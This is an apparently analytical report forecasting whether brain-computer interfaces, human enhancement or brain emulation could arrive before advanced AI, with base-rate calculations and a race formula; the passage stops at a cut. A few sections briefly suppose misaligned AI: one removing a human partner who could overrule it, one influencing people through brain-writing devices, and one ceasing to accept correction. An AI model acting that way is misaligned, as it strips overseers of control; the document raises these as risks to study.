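Journalists rarely write about forecasts that came true on schedule. A list such as PC Gamer's, which adds self-driving cars and a city on Mars to Neuralink's dates, doesn't include the total number of forecasts made, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) describe a similar gap in the cancer project, which tested findings that laboratories had promoted but didn't measure how often laboratories set aside real effects.

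A developer can also miss its deadlines for a milestone and still reach it later. Levy's list of missed deadlines came out in March 2023. The FDA gave its permission two months later, and the first patient had an implant within eleven months of the list. A reader who concluded from the list that Neuralink would never implant a device in a patient would have made a worse forecast than Musk did.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. The physiologist who asserted in 1978 that cochlear implants could not work was wrong, and a million people now use them. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* rejected the 8-to-10-year forecast in 2017, saying "it's not going to happen", and with only months left it appears to have been right.

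### Covid-19 vaccines arrived sooner than experts expected

In late June 2020, Kimmelman's group asked 28 vaccine experts for their best guess, soonest date and latest date for three milestones. *McGill-CMU Study* (Kish, 2020) gives the averages.

| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | November 2020 |
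| Vaccine available to those at highest risk | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | April 2021, when every US adult became eligible |

All three events came before the experts' average estimate of the soonest date. The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit, but Pfizer's showed about 90% efficacy. US officials came closer with their target of early 2021, which had seemed too hopeful. The public also came slightly closer. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of lay people by the same research group, found that the median American guess for general availability was August 2021.

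A forecast based only on past development times would have been far less accurate than the experts' forecasts. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, a review from August 2020, gives development times of 15 to 28 years for four earlier vaccines. Those figures describe single products that moved from one stage to the next as money allowed. In 2020 governments paid for many candidates at once, and three were already in phase 3 trials when the experts answered. The review's failure rates imply that a product in phase 3 has about a 49% chance of approval. If the three candidates were independent, there was an 87% chance that at least one would succeed. They were not fully independent, since all targeted the same virus, but the calculation shows why a field can move much faster than its typical product.

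*Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* surveyed more than 1,000 virus researchers in May 2020. Most correctly thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months, but they were less accurate about treatments. They favoured the antiviral remdesivir and expected little from dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that soon turned out to save lives.

### How much weight a developer's date deserves

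While a technology is still being tested in animals or its first few patients, a forecaster should treat the developer's date as about the earliest plausible one and take the central estimate from a base rate. The trial leaders' forecasts of timing contained almost no information beyond the base rate, and Neuralink's actual waits were two to three times as long as it had stated. A developer's opinion on whether the technology will work deserves more weight than the date, because the trial leaders could partly tell good prospects from bad, but it should still be lowered, by 16 percentage points on average in that survey.

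A forecast date deserves more weight once the remaining steps are few, funded and under way. The vaccine makers met all three conditions by the summer of 2020, whereas Neuralink met none in 2017 and still lacked permission for a trial in November 2022. No study has measured exactly how much weight to give a date between those extremes, so forecasters have to judge case by case.

This puts late 2028 at the early end of the range for a first human trial of the circulatronics chips. Treatments that reached people took a median of five years to do so, which would put the trial in about 2030, but only half of all treatments reached people.

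## Which AI strategies need these technologies, and what must the technology be able to do?

A first human trial of the circulatronics chips in about 2030 would not be enough for any of the main AI strategies that depend on such technology. The trial would test whether a few patients can safely carry the chips, while most of the strategies need healthy people to use an interface that does far more. One strategy, teaching AI systems about human values from brain recordings, needs much less and might be able to start with a few volunteers.

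Robert Long's *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021) distinguishes three ways a brain-computer interface (BCI) could matter for AI: it could merge people with AI, make people more intelligent, or supply data for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want). Other writers hope that BCIs will help scientists copy a brain into a computer, or that nanorobots will replace the interfaces' electrodes.

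### Merging people with AI

Vance writes in *The Merge* that "the Merge" is Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Elon Musk described his version in a 2016 interview that Long quotes. Musk said that people already have a digital extension of themselves, but the link between it and the brain is too slow. He argued that a faster link would make a person a "symbiote" of human and AI, and that if everyone who wanted this could have it, nobody would need to fear an AI dictator, "because we are the AI collectively".

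In a 2017 article on Neuralink, Tim Urban tried to explain how merging with AI would feel. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", although the urge comes from the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in drives and emotions. Musk expects AI to become another layer of the mind in the same way, with answers that feel like one's own ideas.

Musk's more recent statements are mostly about speed. *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024) reports that in 2024 he described Neuralink's long-term goal as a closer symbiosis with AI through faster communication. *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (Tesla North, 2025) quotes him comparing the effect of the company's hardware on the brain to an upgrade from a 56-kilobit modem to broadband. Broadband at 100 megabits per second is about 1,800 times as fast as that modem. Conversation with a vocabulary of about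 a thousand words carries at most 27 bits per second, so the same improvement over talking would require nearly 50,000 bits per second. The speech BCI that reached 78 words a minute delivered at most 13 bits per second.

Musk's predictions also give the plan a tight deadline. In July 2026 he said that AI may surpass human intelligence within five years (Ingham, 2026). The next month he told Walter Isaacson on *The Builders* that people may no longer be in control once AI is far more intelligent than they are. On that schedule, a merge meant to keep people in control would have to happen by about 2031. Neuralink hoped to implant its first healthy person by 2030, which would leave about a year to reach everybody else.

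OpenAI CEO Sam Altman argued in his essay "The merge" that two species that both want to dominate the planet will end up in conflict, so people and AI should become one team. He thought a merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. The friendship needs no new technology, but it doesn't prevent the chatbot's successor from having its own goals.

Altman is now a co-founder of Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026 from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines* describes the company's first line of research, which combines ultrasound with engineered proteins. Electrodes detect only the neurons near them, whereas ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain and still distinguish points about a tenth of a millimetre apart. The proteins would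 sit in neurons and make the neurons' activity easier to detect with ultrasound.

Delivering the proteins would probably require gene therapy, and no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. The first device might have to sit on the membrane around the brain, with an external one possible later. Merge Labs plans to start with medical trials and eventually get the technology to as many people as possible. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, says, "It will probably take many years."

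The case for the company also differs from Musk's in 2016. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents the investment as a way to let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI", and Blania told Core Memory that an interface would help people be more creative and understand more. Those are reasons to buy a product, and they would apply even if it did nothing to keep AI under control. Investors may also be counting on pressure to keep up. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that people in Silicon Valley expect advanced AI to make humans willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

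Merging people with AI needs an interface that covers much of the brain in fine detail. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to control a cursor but far too little for thoughts spread across many regions. Aleph, which is developing an ultrasound interface, has produced a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain without opening the skull. It hopes to infer neural activity from changes in blood flow, but those changes lag behind the neurons by seconds. Some research could tolerate that delay, but it would be too long for a conversation with an AI that is supposed to feel like thinking.

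### Kurzweil's route to the same goal

Ray Kurzweil wants a similar merge but expects nanorobots to provide the connection in the 2030s. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old company with $27 million in funding. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the company's plan, in which users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Kurzweil thinks phones slow people's access to AI and says the aim is to merge the phone with the brain.

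Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. The plan closely resembles BrainSTORMS, the DARPA project in which stimulation worked in animals but recording remained largely theoretical. A merge needs both stimulation and recording, so the next milestone for Kurzweil's strategy is an animal experiment in which particles read detailed brain activity. The usual stages of human testing begin only after that.

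### Making people more intelligent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), have made the best-known recent call for enhancing human intelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people are not yet good enough at telling a real solution to alignment from one that only seems right. They compare today's researchers to alchemists who sincerely believed they were about to make gold. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

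They prefer enhanced people to AI researchers because a modestly enhanced person would still have a human brain and human emotions. The main danger would be a power grab by the enhanced group. They think that starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and designing a good institution around them would make this risk manageable, though not easy.

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan requires halting AI development first. They write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because it needs many upgraded researchers with years or decades to work. They are thinking mainly of biotechnology rather than implants, and they say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work.

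Others who favour enhancement also tend to put genetics first. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* surveys ways to produce many people who are very good at solving difficult problems. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a list of projects that funders might support, gives reprogenetics (the use of genetic technology in reproduction) a full section and everything else only subsections. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that brain implants could in theory be much faster, because they would work in adults, while reprogenetics can help only future children, who would then have to grow up.

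An implant that improves thinking would have to differ from the ones in trials, which help people express thoughts they already have. *Prosthetic connectivity* (tsvibt, 2022) proposes an implant that adds connections between distant parts of the same brain, instead of connecting the brain to a computer. The closest thing to a demonstrated cognitive gain is DARPA's memory implant, which improved scores on one picture-memory task in people with epilepsy.

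Proving a gain in healthy people would take a larger trial than the one behind NEO's approval. Suppose an implant raises scores on a reasoning test by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 16 / 0.5² = 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. All 128 healthy volunteers would have brain surgery, and half would then have their device left switched off, as in the depression trials. A gain of this size would still be far smaller than the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

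The technology also has to arrive well before advanced AI, because its users need time to do the work. If advanced AI is 15 years away, and the researchers need two years to adapt to their implants and eight more to solve the problem, surgeons have to start operating within five years.

An enhancement strategy could instead aim to improve government by giving officials and political leaders better judgement. This might mean enhancing fewer people than a research programme would need, but they would have to be the people in power, who may be the least willing to have brain surgery. Judgement is also harder to test than memory.

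In 2023, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, suggested a political use that requires no enhancement. Leaders in the United States and China might use an interface to prove to each other that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. A few users on each side would be enough, but the device would have to work on people with strong reasons to try to fool it.

### Teaching AI systems from brain data

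Long's own interest is in the third use, which he calls alignment aid. Developers already train AI systems on what people write and on their ratings of the systems' answers. Brain recordings could add to this in several ways:

- A system could learn to imitate a person's brain activity along with their words, in the hope that it would learn to think more as people do.
- A recording could replace a simple yes or no with a fuller measure of how someone reacted to an answer.
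- Recordings could help rule out some mistaken theories about what people value, when their words and behaviour fit several theories equally well.

All of these require only reading from the brain, and Long thinks existing devices worn outside the head might be good enough. If so, the technology has already reached the milestone, and the open question is whether the data helps.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who contributed many of the ideas, asked how much meaningful information half an hour of brain recording contains compared with half an hour of typing. Typing 36 words a minute from a thousand-word vocabulary gives at most about 11,000 bits. A cap with 64 electrodes, each taking 250 16-bit measurements a second, gives about 460 million bits. But nearly all of that is noise or is irrelevant to the question the person is answering, and nobody knows whether the rest contains more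 useful information than a rating from one to ten.

Researchers would also have to work out which signals correspond to which feelings. A commenter on Long's post suggested that a recording might reveal a dozen simultaneous reactions, such as amusement, disgust and excitement, which few people could report separately. The commenter added that some of the relevant brain regions are too deep for a cap to pick up much. Pupils, heart rate and facial expressions would be easier to measure, but the safety researchers Long spoke to knew of no work using even those, partly because language data is much cheaper.

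More data could also make some AI systems harder to correct. Some proposed systems defer to people because they are uncertain what people want. Another commenter pointed out that such a system may stop accepting correction once it can predict its users accurately.

The more ambitious versions need far more people than the few volunteers in a small experiment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a summary of a meeting of 16 researchers, includes a proposal to measure the well-being of all of humanity through cheap interfaces and train AI systems to improve it. That would require as many users as a merge, although the devices could be much simpler.

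### Speeding up brain emulation

A whole-brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav (2021) explains that emulations are appealing because they would share most human values and could run faster than biological brains, so a team of them could do years of alignment research in months. Better brain-computer interfaces might bring emulation closer by showing how living brains work.

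Electrodes would supply only part of what emulation needs, because they record when a neuron fires but not how it connects to thousands of others. Mapping those connections is a separate field with a long way to go. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a January 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant observed that scientists had only just mapped a fruit fly's neurons and still could not recreate what its brain does. A human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons. Electrodes also destroy some cells for every cell they record, and according to the workshop summary, the present ratio is far too high for recording a whole brain.

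A single successful emulation could be copied, which gives emulation a great advantage over an implant because it would need one volunteer rather than thousands of patients. But an emulation that could copy and improve itself might become as hard to control as the AI it was meant to manage.

Shulman thinks emulation is a relatively promising project to attempt with the help of early advanced AI. He warns that understanding parts of the brain could give AI developers new ideas before anyone can emulate a whole brain. He therefore thinks emulation is more likely to follow advanced AI than to help people prepare for it.

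### The milestones compared

| Strategy | What the technology must do | Milestone needed | Number of users | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging people with AI, by implant or ultrasound | Read from and write to much of the brain, quickly and in detail | Use by healthy people | Anyone who wants it, so probably many millions | Before AI can do without human partners |
| The same, by nanorobots or particles | The same, without surgery | Use by healthy people, but first an animal result for detailed reading | The same | The same |
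| More intelligent researchers | Produce a large and lasting gain in reasoning | Use by healthy people, after a controlled trial of the gain | A large group | Years or decades before advanced AI |
| Better judgement in government | Improve judgement | Use by healthy people, after a controlled trial of the gain | A few hundred, but the right ones | Before the main decisions about AI |
| Verifying a treaty | Detect lies by people trying to hide them | Use by healthy people | A few on each side | Before the treaty |
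| Teaching AI systems from brain data | Record reactions that words and ratings miss | First human use | A few volunteers for a test, perhaps millions for the largest version | Before developers train the systems concerned |
| Brain emulation | Record enough to simulate a person | A working emulation, which is not a medical milestone | One | Years before advanced AI, or soon after it |

The user numbers are rough because few proponents give any. No implanted BCI has gone further than approval for people with paralysis, which is not enough for any strategy that needs healthy users.

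### Would a merge keep people in control?

niplav looked for a clear account of what merging with an AI would involve and found none, and was worried that Neuralink had been built on a vision with "no clearly articulated path to success". Urban's comparison with the limbic system doesn't supply one. The limbic system is not a more intelligent planner with goals of its own, while an AI system might be.

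The possible meanings niplav considers are more specific. A person could rate the outcomes an AI proposes, follow its reasoning as it happens and object to suspicious steps, or take over a risky part of its job, such as long-term planning. Someone with a screen and keyboard can already do most of this, so an interface mainly makes it faster.

A constant speed-up doesn't last long against a technology that keeps improving. If an interface makes people *k* times as effective at supervising AI, and AI becomes twice as capable every *d* years, the interface buys

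*d* × log₂(*k*) years.

If AI capability doubles every year, an interface that made people twice as effective would offset one year of AI progress, and one that made them ten times as effective would offset 3.3 years. Once AI is better than people at most of a task, the human also slows the pair down, and companies that leave the human out will tend to win. An AI whose goals differed from its human partner's would also have a reason to remove a partner who could overrule it.

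A device that writes to the brain could even make people easier to control, because a hostile AI could use it to influence them directly. niplav doubts that brains can resist this as well as they resist verbal persuasion. Devices that only read from the brain avoid this risk, which is another advantage of Long's proposal.

A defender of merging could fairly reply that a year or two is valuable if it comes when developers are deciding how to build the first very capable systems. But the interface would then be helping people who are solving the problem some other way, whereas Musk claimed that the merge itself would solve it.

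### Would enhancement help enough, and in time?

Shulman agrees that enhancement could help with alignment if many people had it before advanced AI. He doubts that much will be available by then, and argues that the options on offer could keep people level with AI for at most a few weeks or months, because AI would keep improving quickly while brains stayed much the same. Enhancement would therefore have to help early, by improving initial decisions such as those needed to align the first advanced systems.

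He also expects large gains in adults to be difficult, because much of the difference between people's abilities arises while the brain is developing. He thinks faster communication is the wrong goal, because people are limited mostly by how fast they think, and a helpful AI would understand them well enough through speech.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion raised two further objections. The first was that a person with an IQ of 200 could not control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another participant answered that the enhanced person would only have to design an AI whose goals matched ours, and would not then need to control it. The second objection was that any computer good enough to extend a mind usefully would itself be a superintelligence. That is a serious problem for a merge, but less so for an implant like the one tsvibt proposed, whose electronics only carry signals between parts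 of the brain.

More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. niplav notes that the developers now taking this risk are already very intelligent, so they may lack wisdom rather than intelligence. A company could reserve its implants for safety researchers, but investors would want a larger market and rivals might develop the same device. tsvibt (2025) argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that enhancement still reduces the risk overall, though a later post expresses uncertainty about this. The effect probably depends on who gets the technology first, which no proponent can reliably control.

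### The case for investing anyway

Work on interfaces takes little away from other work on AI safety. It employs neuroscientists, surgeons and device engineers, few of whom would otherwise study alignment. Much of the money comes from investors who want a medical or consumer product, as with Merge Labs and Subsense. Even if the technology comes too late to affect AI, paralysed people may still benefit.

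This is a better reason to let companies continue than to spend safety money on them. niplav thinks BCI research does some good but expects more from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised the estimated value of BCI research by a factor of about 1.5, but still ranked it below interpretability. Safety funders might do the most good by paying for projects that no company will, such as a small test of whether brain recordings improve an AI system's training.

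The participants in the 2023 workshop judged that the strategies with the most potential for alignment were also the least feasible and the slowest. They ranked the strategies within a two-hour meeting, and the organisers filled in the part on costs themselves because nobody joined that group. The ranking is therefore best read as informed opinion. The participants wanted to keep exploring all the strategies because so little was known about any of them.

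The value of starting work on enhancement now depends heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives. *New cause area*, a 2026 post by tsvibt, accepts that a pause in AI development is the top priority, but argues that the world would still need a way out of the pause. tsvibt estimates that even if advanced AI is more likely than not within 15 years, having strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by roughly one percentage point.

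That is plausible on simple assumptions. Suppose advanced AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, with even odds by year 15. It then has a 16% chance of not arriving by year 40 and a 10% chance of not arriving by year 50. Bringing enhancement forward from year 50 to year 40 would therefore put it ahead of AI in an extra 6% of cases. If it prevented a catastrophe in one in six of those, the risk of catastrophe would fall by one percentage point. With even odds of AI by year five instead, the extra share would be only 0.3%, and the benefit would be a twentieth as large.

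A long halt would restore most of the benefit, but it would have to last until the technology was developed and the people using it had done their work. If development took 20 years and the work took another 10, governments would have to enforce the halt for 30 years. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who works on gene editing, argued for preparing anyway, because winning a pause without a plan for using the time would be a waste.

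## How can the record be turned into a forecast of what arrives first?

To estimate whether a technology will be ready before advanced AI, a forecaster combines the chance that it ever arrives, the time it would take and the date of advanced AI. The inputs here are either averages over very different treatments or assumptions, so the percentages below illustrate the method and would change with better data.

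### What one good result adds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the treatment will succeed) / P(result if it will fail)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If candidates that later succeed and those that later fail do equally well in animals, the ratio is 1 and a good animal result doesn't change the forecast.

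The data from Ineichen and colleagues give rough inputs: about 5% of treatments won approval, for odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and 79% of animal studies were positive. The assumption most favorable to animal studies is that every treatment that will win approval does well in its animal study. Those treatments then account for 5 of the 79 percentage points, and failures for the other 74. Since failures make up 95% of treatments, 74/95 of them, or 78%, also do well in animals. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.78, or about 1.3, and a positive animal study raises the chance of approval from 5% to 6.3%.

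Under slightly less generous assumptions, a forecaster learns more from a negative animal result than from a positive one. If 90% of treatments that are eventually approved do well in their animal study, a positive result raises the chance of approval from 5% to 5.7%, while a negative result cuts it to 2.4%.

The 79% and the 5% describe different groups of treatments. The 79% comes only from treatments with several published animal studies, and laboratories tend to keep studying a treatment that looks promising. The share of positive results among first studies of new ideas may be lower, which would make each positive result more informative. If it were 40%, a positive result could raise the chance of approval to 12.5%. Laboratories also leave some negative results unpublished, but the published share is the right one to use for a forecaster who sees only the results in journals.

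A result that occurs in a share *r* of studies can multiply the probability of success by at most 1/*r*, so only a rare result can raise it much. In an invented example, an implant still works after three years in monkeys. Half of the implants that will eventually succeed would pass this test, but only a tenth of those that will fail. The likelihood ratio is 5, and the chance of approval rises from 5% to 21%. It would take six or seven ordinary positive studies to raise the chance as much, and they would have to be independent of each other, unlike repeats in the same kind of mouse.

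Most of the treatments used to calculate the 5% probably also had a good result in animals, so the starting figure already reflects much of this evidence. The calculations below therefore keep 5% for a technology with one ordinary success in mice.

### The chance of arriving by a given date

In short form, the formula that combines failure and delay is P(*t*) = *p* × *G*(*t*), where *p* is the chance of ever reaching the milestone and *G*(*t*) is the share of eventual successes that arrive within *t* years. The simplest curve for *G* is the exponential, which needs only a median lag, *L*:

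*G*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*L*)

Half of the successes arrive in the first *L* years, half of the rest in the next *L* years, and so on. The median lags that Ineichen and colleagues report suit this formula well because they cover only treatments that reached the milestone, and *p* accounts for those that did not.

| Milestone | Chance of ever reaching it | Median lag | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
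|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human study | 50% | 5 years | 17% | 38% |
| Randomised trial | 40% | 7 years | 10% | 25% |
| Approval | 5% | 10 years | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The three-year figures are too high, especially for approval, because an exponential curve leaves out the time needed for safety tests, a small human trial and a larger one. Under such a curve, a technology that will succeed is as likely to win approval in the month after the mouse paper as in any other month before it arrives.

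A more realistic curve adds up several successive waits. Suppose approval takes three stages, each with its own exponential wait, and the median total wait is still 10 years. Only 4.8% of eventual successes then arrive within three years, compared with 19% under the single exponential, and the overall chance of approval within three years falls from 0.9% to 0.24%. The two curves meet at 10 years, and by 20 years the three-stage curve is higher, with 90% of successes approved instead of 75%. The single exponential is still useful because it makes the comparison with AI very simple.

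### A race between two uncertain dates

Suppose the wait for advanced AI is also exponential, with median *A*. At any moment, the chance that the technology arrives next is proportional to 1/*L*, and the chance that AI does is proportional to 1/*A*. Among technologies that would eventually arrive, the share that come first is therefore

(1/*L*) / (1/*L* + 1/*A*) = *A* / (*A* + *L*)

Including the technologies that never arrive gives

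P(technology first) = *p* × *A* / (*A* + *L*)

A technology with a 5% chance of ever winning approval and a median lag of 10 years has a 1.2% chance of winning approval before advanced AI arrives if the median wait for AI is three years, and a 3.3% chance if that wait is 20 years. The chance can't exceed 5% however long AI takes, because 95% of such technologies never win approval.

When AI is much closer than the technology, the formula is roughly *p* × *A*/*L*, so doubling the chance of success, doubling the wait for AI or halving the lag would each roughly double the result. When AI is much further away than the technology, only the chance of success matters much.

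The three-stage curve gives 0.8% for a median AI wait of three years and 3.5% for 20 years, so the shortcut is wrong mainly when AI is close. With a three-year median, much of the technology's chance of arriving first comes from cases where AI is late. An exponential wait with that median leaves a 25% chance that AI takes more than six years and a 10% chance that it takes more than ten. If AI arrived in exactly three years, the technology's chance would be 0.9% with the exponential lag and 0.24% with the three-stage one. A planner who funds such a technology is therefore betting largely on AI taking longer than expected.

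The formula assumes that the two waits are independent, but they won't be if AI speeds up medical research before it can do most human work.

### When will advanced AI arrive?

Forecasts current in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they are about different kinds of AI. Most use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave even odds of it by 2028. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, and would follow three to six years later. By November 2026, his provisional estimate for minimal AGI was 65%, according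 to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, down from the three to five he gave earlier in the year (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to Legg's full AGI. On that definition, Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 is earlier than Legg's, though Legg's headline number looks more aggressive.

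The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the shortest timeline for a demanding definition. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. The biggest single reason is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's own model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November, even with its most aggressive member's assumptions. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote the post quickly and may have made modelling errors. Some of their supporting calculations also use companies' reports of their own productivity, which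 may be too optimistic.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the arrival of the first general AI system at November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a single system to meet several criteria, including reliably passing a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to catch it out. The site's forecast for a "weakly general" system is September 2027.

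Surveys give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a median of 2047 from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The date is for "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts derive such dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

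The same survey's median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. The 2026 review attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment, but AI Impacts defined this milestone only by when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 69-year gap between two such similar questions suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers.

A newer panel forecasts a later arrival still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, put it at 2047. To meet the study's strict definition of AGI, a commercially available system has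 to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so a forecaster shouldn't put it straight into the race formula. With an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Drawing a straight line between the panel's 50% and 75% points puts that in about 2057.

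### Choosing between three years and twenty

Recent experience favours forecasts of earlier arrival. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

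Researchers' forecasts about mathematics were especially far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI also nearly reached the level forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel before the panel's survey had closed. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey started in April, and by 8 May a model had reached 3.1 hours.

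This evidence covers benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue more than jobs. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. A definition that requires AI to outdo nearly every professional at a competitive cost could therefore still take much longer to meet than one based on ability alone.

Adjusting Hassabis's forecast for company leaders' past error gives a range of two to nine years, although an error measured over months may not carry over to years. A median of three years is a reasonable main case for AI that can do most human cognitive work, with 20 years as the slow case. The table shows the race under each forecast, counting from December 2026 and assuming a 5% chance of approval and a median lag of 10 years.

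| Forecast | AI that has to exist | Median date | Wait for AI | Chance of approval first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Does the cognitive tasks most people do | 65% before 2028 | About 0.7 years | 0.3% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automates all white-collar work | About the end of 2027 | About 1 year | 0.5% |
| Hassabis, in Kanchwala | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | 2.5 years | 1.0% |
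| Metaculus, general AI | One system that passes several tests | November 2030 | 4 years | 1.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 20 years | 3.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outdoes nearly all professionals at moderate cost | About 2057, after the correction above | 31 years | 3.8% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | 90 years | 4.5% |

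A forecaster who is unsure when AI will arrive should calculate the technology's chance of arriving first for each possible date, then average those chances rather than the dates. With a 75% weight on AI arriving in three years and a 25% weight on 20 years, the average chance is 1.7%. Averaging the dates first gives a wait of 7.25 years and a chance of 2.1%, which is too high because each additional year of waiting adds less to the technology's chance.

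Forecasts of the wait for AI can also change much faster than the record of medical translation. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The lags for implants did not change comparably, so a planner needs to repeat the calculation whenever AI forecasts move.

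Metaculus forecasters give a 0.5% chance that someone will upload a human mind, meaning copy it into a computer, before AGI, and a 4.5% chance that this will have happened within five years after AGI. Fewer than a hundred people answered each question, and probabilities this small are hard to judge, but the answers fit Shulman's view that brain emulation is more likely to follow advanced AI than to precede it.

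### Many attempts at once

A field can succeed when most of its projects fail. If each of *n* independent projects has a chance *P* of coming first, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*

If twenty independent projects each have a 1.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 21%. Having many projects helped covid-19 vaccines arrive sooner than the history of single vaccines suggested.

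But all twenty projects have to finish before the same AI arrives, so if it arrives next year, they will all be too late. Allowing for this shared deadline lowers the 21% only slightly, to just under 20%.

Shared technical obstacles can matter more. Suppose all twenty projects depend on sending enough power through a human skull, and there is a 25% chance that a device can do this safely. If so, each project has a 20% chance of eventual approval; otherwise, none can be approved. Each project's overall chance of approval is still 5%, but the chance that at least one is approved before AI arrives falls to 13%. In the extreme case where all the projects succeed or fail together, that chance is 1.2%, the same as for a single project.

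The forecaster must also count only projects that could serve the plan. Twenty teams working on brain implants may include several that treat epilepsy, several that restore touch and only one that tries to improve memory. The other 19 might help that team by solving problems with batteries or surgery, but approval of their implants would not give the planner a memory implant.

### From approval to what the strategy needs

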